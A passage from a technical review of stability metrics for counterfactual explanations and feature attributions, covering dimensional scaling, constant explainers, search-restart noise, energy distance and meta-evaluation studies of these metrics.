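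Measuring the gap is also the check for a hidden jump that needs the least computation. With an exact solver, it takes one extra run to find the nearest counterfactual that lies at least a chosen distance from the first. By comparison, a worst-case search with the 2018 budget of 200 explanations would take about 19 hours for a single input at DiCE's speed on the online news data. However, the gap only covers the runner-up that the solver found, and exact solvers are practical only for small networks. Restarting an approximate search from distant points can supply candidates, but it may miss the closest one.

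### Many features make gradual movement look like instability

With noise of 0.02 per feature, the expected squared movement of the counterfactual is 0.02² × 99 = 0.0396 for a straight boundary in 100 dimensions, and 4 × 0.0062 = 0.0248 for the interval with input 0.05. The straight boundary gets the worse score, even though its counterfactual never moves farther than the input, while the interval's can move 40 times as far as the input. At this noise level, the straight boundary scores worse whenever there are 64 or more features.

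Dividing each score by the expected squared length of the noise (0.04 for 100 features and 0.0004 for one) puts the two scores in the right order. The straight boundary then scores 0.99 and the interval scores 62.

The correction does not help when a model has both the jump and many features. Suppose a model with 100 features rejects everything whose first feature is strictly between −1 and 1, and the input has a first feature of 0.05. The noise in the other 99 features moves every counterfactual a little, which can hide the rare jump. The table compares this model with one that has only the boundary at 1.

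| Measure | One boundary | Two boundaries | Effect of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual points, squared Euclidean | 0.0396 | 0.0644 | +63% |
| Counterfactual points, Euclidean | 0.199 | 0.210 | +6% |
| Counterfactual points, Manhattan | 1.580 | 1.592 | +0.8% |
| Recommended changes, squared Euclidean | 0.0004 | 0.024 | about 60 times as large |

With Manhattan distance, sampling error would hide the jump in almost any experiment. Artelt and colleagues report medians of this distance, which would barely change if 0.6% of copies jumped. Recommended changes reveal the jump because noise in the other features does not alter what the person has to do. Computing them requires only a subtraction and no extra explanations.

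Artelt and colleagues say that one cause of instability is that small differences add up across dimensions, but only people who receive the whole counterfactual as a target would notice the combined difference.

### Stability that comes from ignoring the input

An explainer that returns the same accepted point for every rejected input has a local instability of 0 and a validity of 100%. Its fault shows only in the distance between the inputs and their counterfactuals. In the interval example, if the fixed point is 1 and the inputs are spread evenly across the interval, the average distance is 1, compared with 0.5 for the nearest counterfactual.

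Real explainers rarely go that far, but any pull towards a common point gives part of the same benefit. With a straight boundary, suppose an explainer returns the midpoint between the nearest counterfactual and a fixed accepted point. The midpoint is always valid, and when the input changes, it moves exactly half as far as the nearest counterfactual. This halves the instability score, although the explainer makes no better use of the input. In the earlier two-feature example, with the input (−1, −1) and the fixed point (0.6, 0.8), the distance from the input to the counterfactual rises from 1.4 to 1.9.

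Where no normal ranges are available, the method of Wang and colleagues replaces feature values with those of a single guide point that has the desired prediction. If it had to replace every feature, everyone would get the same counterfactual, but it replaces as few as it can. In their experiments with normal ranges, Wang and colleagues also measured cost, as the average change in each feature's percentile rank. Their method had a slightly lower cost than the others, so distant counterfactuals do not explain its stability in those experiments.

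The plausible counterfactuals of Artelt and colleagues can't be checked this way, because their table gives no cost. The figures can still be used to estimate how much the wine results depend on comparing points rather than recommended changes. The noise had an expected Manhattan length of 10.4, and the plausible counterfactuals moved by only about 2, so the recommended changes must typically have moved by about 8 or more. For nearest counterfactuals at a single straight boundary, the same noise would move the recommended change by at most 2.9 on average. Judged by recommended changes, the plausible counterfactuals would probably have been less stable than the nearest ones.

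Counterfactuals in dense regions of the data can still be useful. A lender that tells people which income and debt to aim for gives steadier advice if those targets stay close to the incomes and debts of many real customers. But much of the large gain on the wine data probably came from counterfactuals that followed the input less closely.

More stable counterfactuals do not always have higher costs. The survey by Jiang and colleagues describes theoretical results on model multiplicity that link plausible counterfactuals to higher costs, but in another study, several explainers designed for robustness often found lower-cost counterfactuals than ordinary explainers did.

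Three further checks expose stability of this kind:

- Compare recommended changes as well as points. With 100 features and noise of 0.02, a fixed point gives an expected squared movement of 0 for points but 0.04 for recommended changes, against 0.0004 for the nearest counterfactual at a straight boundary.
- Measure how far apart the counterfactuals of unrelated inputs are. If this distance is also close to zero, the explanations hardly depend on the input.
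- Compare the counterfactuals as a group with real members of the target class. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* reports the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, next to instability and validity. A single repeated point would differ greatly from a varied class, even if that point were realistic.

Attribution methods show signs of a similar problem. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compares LIME, a version of SHAP called Kernel SHAP, and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average. The study used 32 datasets and grouped the models by accuracy into ten bands. For inputs that every model classified correctly, LIME was steadier than Kernel SHAP in all ten bands but also less faithful, meaning that its weights agreed less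 well with how the prediction changed when features were altered. On a scale from −1 to 1, LIME's average faithfulness lay between −0.08 and 0.28, and Kernel SHAP's between 0.28 and 0.57. The models were logistic regressions and tree ensembles, so the result may differ for neural networks.

Developers can also build a model to look stable under ordinary checks. This follows from the work on manipulated models surveyed by Jiang and colleagues.

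### Movement that comes from the search

Gradient search can end in different local minima even when the input stays the same. Suppose the interval model gives an input $x$ the score $|x| - 1$, and the explainer minimises a weighted sum of prediction loss and squared distance, with enough weight on the loss. Whatever the input, a search that starts above 0 then ends near 1, and one that starts below 0 ends near −1. If starting points are random and equally likely to fall on either side of 0, two runs on the same input disagree half the time, and their counterfactuals are about 1 apart on average. For an input of 0.5 and small noise, an exact solver would score 0.

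Wang and colleagues describe a two-feature model in which slightly perturbing the input (0.3, 0) can make the search end at a different minimum. A tester who sees only the two counterfactuals cannot tell whether the perturbation or the starting point caused the difference.

The zero-perturbation baseline, the average distance between repeat runs on the unchanged input, separates variation in the search from sensitivity to the input. In the example above, the baseline is about 1 and the score stays at about 1 when small noise is added, so the noise contributes nothing. Shrinking the noise also helps distinguish them. With an exact solver and an input of 0.05, reducing the standard deviation from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the chance of a jump from 0.6% to about three in ten million. If the score at a single input levels off above zero as the noise shrinks, the search is the likely cause, unless the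 input is exactly equidistant.

More restarts reduce the baseline if the explainer keeps the best result, as Wachter and colleagues recommend. The search then fails only if every start falls on the wrong side.

| Starts per run | Chance of the farther counterfactual (input 0.5) | Average distance between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.004 |

For the input 0.05, the true instability with noise of 0.02 is 0.012. With five starts, search noise ten times as large would hide this instability, but with ten starts it would be detectable, given enough copies.

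Fixing the seed removes this noise but can hide a real jump. If the fixed starting point is above 0, the search returns roughly 1 for 0.01, −0.01 and even −0.9, although the nearest counterfactual to −0.9 is only 0.1 away. The score is almost 0 because the explainer has become nearly constant. This problem can be detected by reporting the distance from each input to its counterfactual, or by checking whether another input's counterfactual is closer.

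A tester who wants one number for the effect of the perturbation can subtract the baselines in a way that allows for different directions of movement. With $c$ and $c'$ as independent runs of the explainer, $\tilde x$ as a perturbed copy and $d$ as Euclidean distance, the quantity is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\,d\big(c(x),c(\tilde x)\big) - \mathbb{E}\,d\big(c(x),c'(x)\big) - \mathbb{E}\,d\big(c(\tilde x),c'(\tilde x)\big)$$

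Statisticians call this the energy distance. It is 0 exactly when the explainer's results have the same distribution for both inputs. With five starts per run, it is about 0.0 for the inputs 0.5 and 0.52 but 3.5 for 0.05 and −0.05. Computing it means running the explainer repeatedly on the copy as well as on the original, which roughly doubles the work.

Published measurements of run-to-run variation are scarce. In one experiment in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, the explainer was run five times on the same 100 students in each of four online courses, with a different seed each time, and its counterfactuals were summarised as feature importance scores. The scores varied much less across those runs than across five models trained with different seeds, and in two of the courses they hardly varied between runs.

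The result shows that search noise can be small, and that it depends on the data even when the explainer is the same. It does not show that the noise is small enough for a perturbation test. Retraining can change a model a great deal, so noise that is small compared with the effect of retraining may still exceed the effect of a slight shift in the input. Also, standard deviations of importance scores do not convert into distances between counterfactuals.

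### Studies that test the metrics

A few researchers have tested the stability metrics themselves, so far on feature attributions. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, introduced MetaQuantus, a framework that checks metrics against two requirements. A metric should give similar results after a slight disturbance of the input image or the network's weights, and clearly different results after a disturbance strong enough to change the prediction. The metrics they tested included the local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity.

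On ImageNet, both metrics met the first requirement well. When Hedström and colleagues ranked three explainers before and after slight disturbances, 90% to 94% of the ranks stayed the same, compared with a third expected from random ranking.

Both metrics often failed the second requirement, which is to rate explanations as worse after a strong disturbance. The local Lipschitz estimate rated them as worse in 43% of cases when the input was disturbed and 50% when the network was, which is no better than chance. Max-sensitivity did so in 45% of cases for the input but only 2% for the network, so the explanations of a disturbed network were nearly always rated at least as stable as the originals.

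Max-sensitivity may still be correct here, since explanations of a scrambled network may really be steady. If so, stability is weak evidence that an explanation is good, as with the constant explainer. Hedström and colleagues make the related point that a reliable metric may still fail to measure the intended quality. Even so, robustness metrics were among the best of the five categories they tested, with overall scores of about 0.61 out of 1.

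Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, tested average and maximum sensitivity on cases where they knew the right answer. They first took explanations directly from a decision tree, which they expected to be perfectly stable, and both metrics were 0.000. They then replaced the explanations with Gaussian noise and the predictions with uniform noise. The scores should have been very poor, but they were 0.010 and 0.011. Both metrics therefore gave almost the same result for random explanations as for perfect ones.

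The published formula cannot explain this result. Two independent draws of that noise differ by about √2 for one pixel and about 14 for 100 pixels, far more than 0.01. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues blame a rule that counts only neighbours with similar predictions, but their formula instead restricts the distance between inputs. If the code drops most neighbours and enters them as zeros, the score would be very low. The result is therefore better evidence of a fault in one implementation than in the metrics.

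The same mistake is easy to make with counterfactuals, because many testers discard copies that change class. If half of the copies change class and the code records a movement of 0 for each, the score is half what it should be. A tester can catch this by running the code on an explainer that returns a randomly chosen training example of the target class at every call. The score should match the average distance between two such examples. Two other useful checks are a constant explainer, which should score 0, and a linear classifier, for which theory gives the exact value.

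The most stable explainer can also depend on the metric. Pereira and colleagues measured average and maximum sensitivity with 20 random perturbations per input. For correctly classified inputs, feature ablation was the most stable by average sensitivity in five of the ten accuracy bands, and LIME was in the other five. By maximum sensitivity, LIME was the most stable in all ten. In the most accurate band, the average change was 0.08 for feature ablation and 0.37 for LIME, while the maximum was 1.48 for feature ablation and 0.34 for LIME. Both rankings can be right because feature ablation is usually steady but occasionally changes sharply.

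LIME's maximum of 0.34 is below its average of 0.37, which is impossible if both come from the same copies measured in the same way. The discrepancy is larger in the band of inputs that every model got wrong. One result for feature ablation there had a maximum of 72.6, so an average over the same 20 copies would have to be at least 3.6, but the highest average reported for that band is 0.86. Pereira and colleagues probably drew new perturbations for each metric, and only one set included the extreme change. If so, their tables contain a real case of the sampling problem in the interval example.

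### Rankings that depend on the kind of change

The choice of perturbation may also alter the ranking of explainers. The best evidence comes from research on changes to the model rather than the input. *Robust to Which Model Change?* tested the same counterfactuals against eight kinds of model change. On breast cancer data, APΔS, an explainer with a probabilistic guarantee for small parameter changes, kept 94% of its counterfactuals valid under such changes. Plain gradient search in the style of Wachter and colleagues kept 96%. When the network was retrained from a new random starting point, APΔS kept 11% and gradient search kept 50%, a gap that a test with only small parameter changes would have missed.

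Small parameter changes altered 0.95% of the models' test predictions on average, while retraining from a new starting point altered 4.6%. Part of the difference is therefore due to the size of the change. Comparisons between input perturbations are ambiguous in the same way, because masking half of the features usually shifts an input much farther than measurement error does.

The evaluation's survival rates also leave out counterfactuals that were invalid before the model changed. On wine quality data, 93% of the valid counterfactuals from an explainer called ROAR-LIME survived the model changes. But only 73% of its counterfactuals were valid to begin with, so 68% of requests produced one that stayed valid, fewer than with a simple nearest-neighbour method.

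These results are only an analogy, because a counterfactual can stay valid after retraining and still change a lot when the input shifts. For input changes, Artelt and colleagues found the same ranking with noise and with masking, but they compared only two kinds of counterfactual. It is still unknown whether a ranking of many explainers on neural networks would stay the same if noise were replaced with masking or real neighbours.
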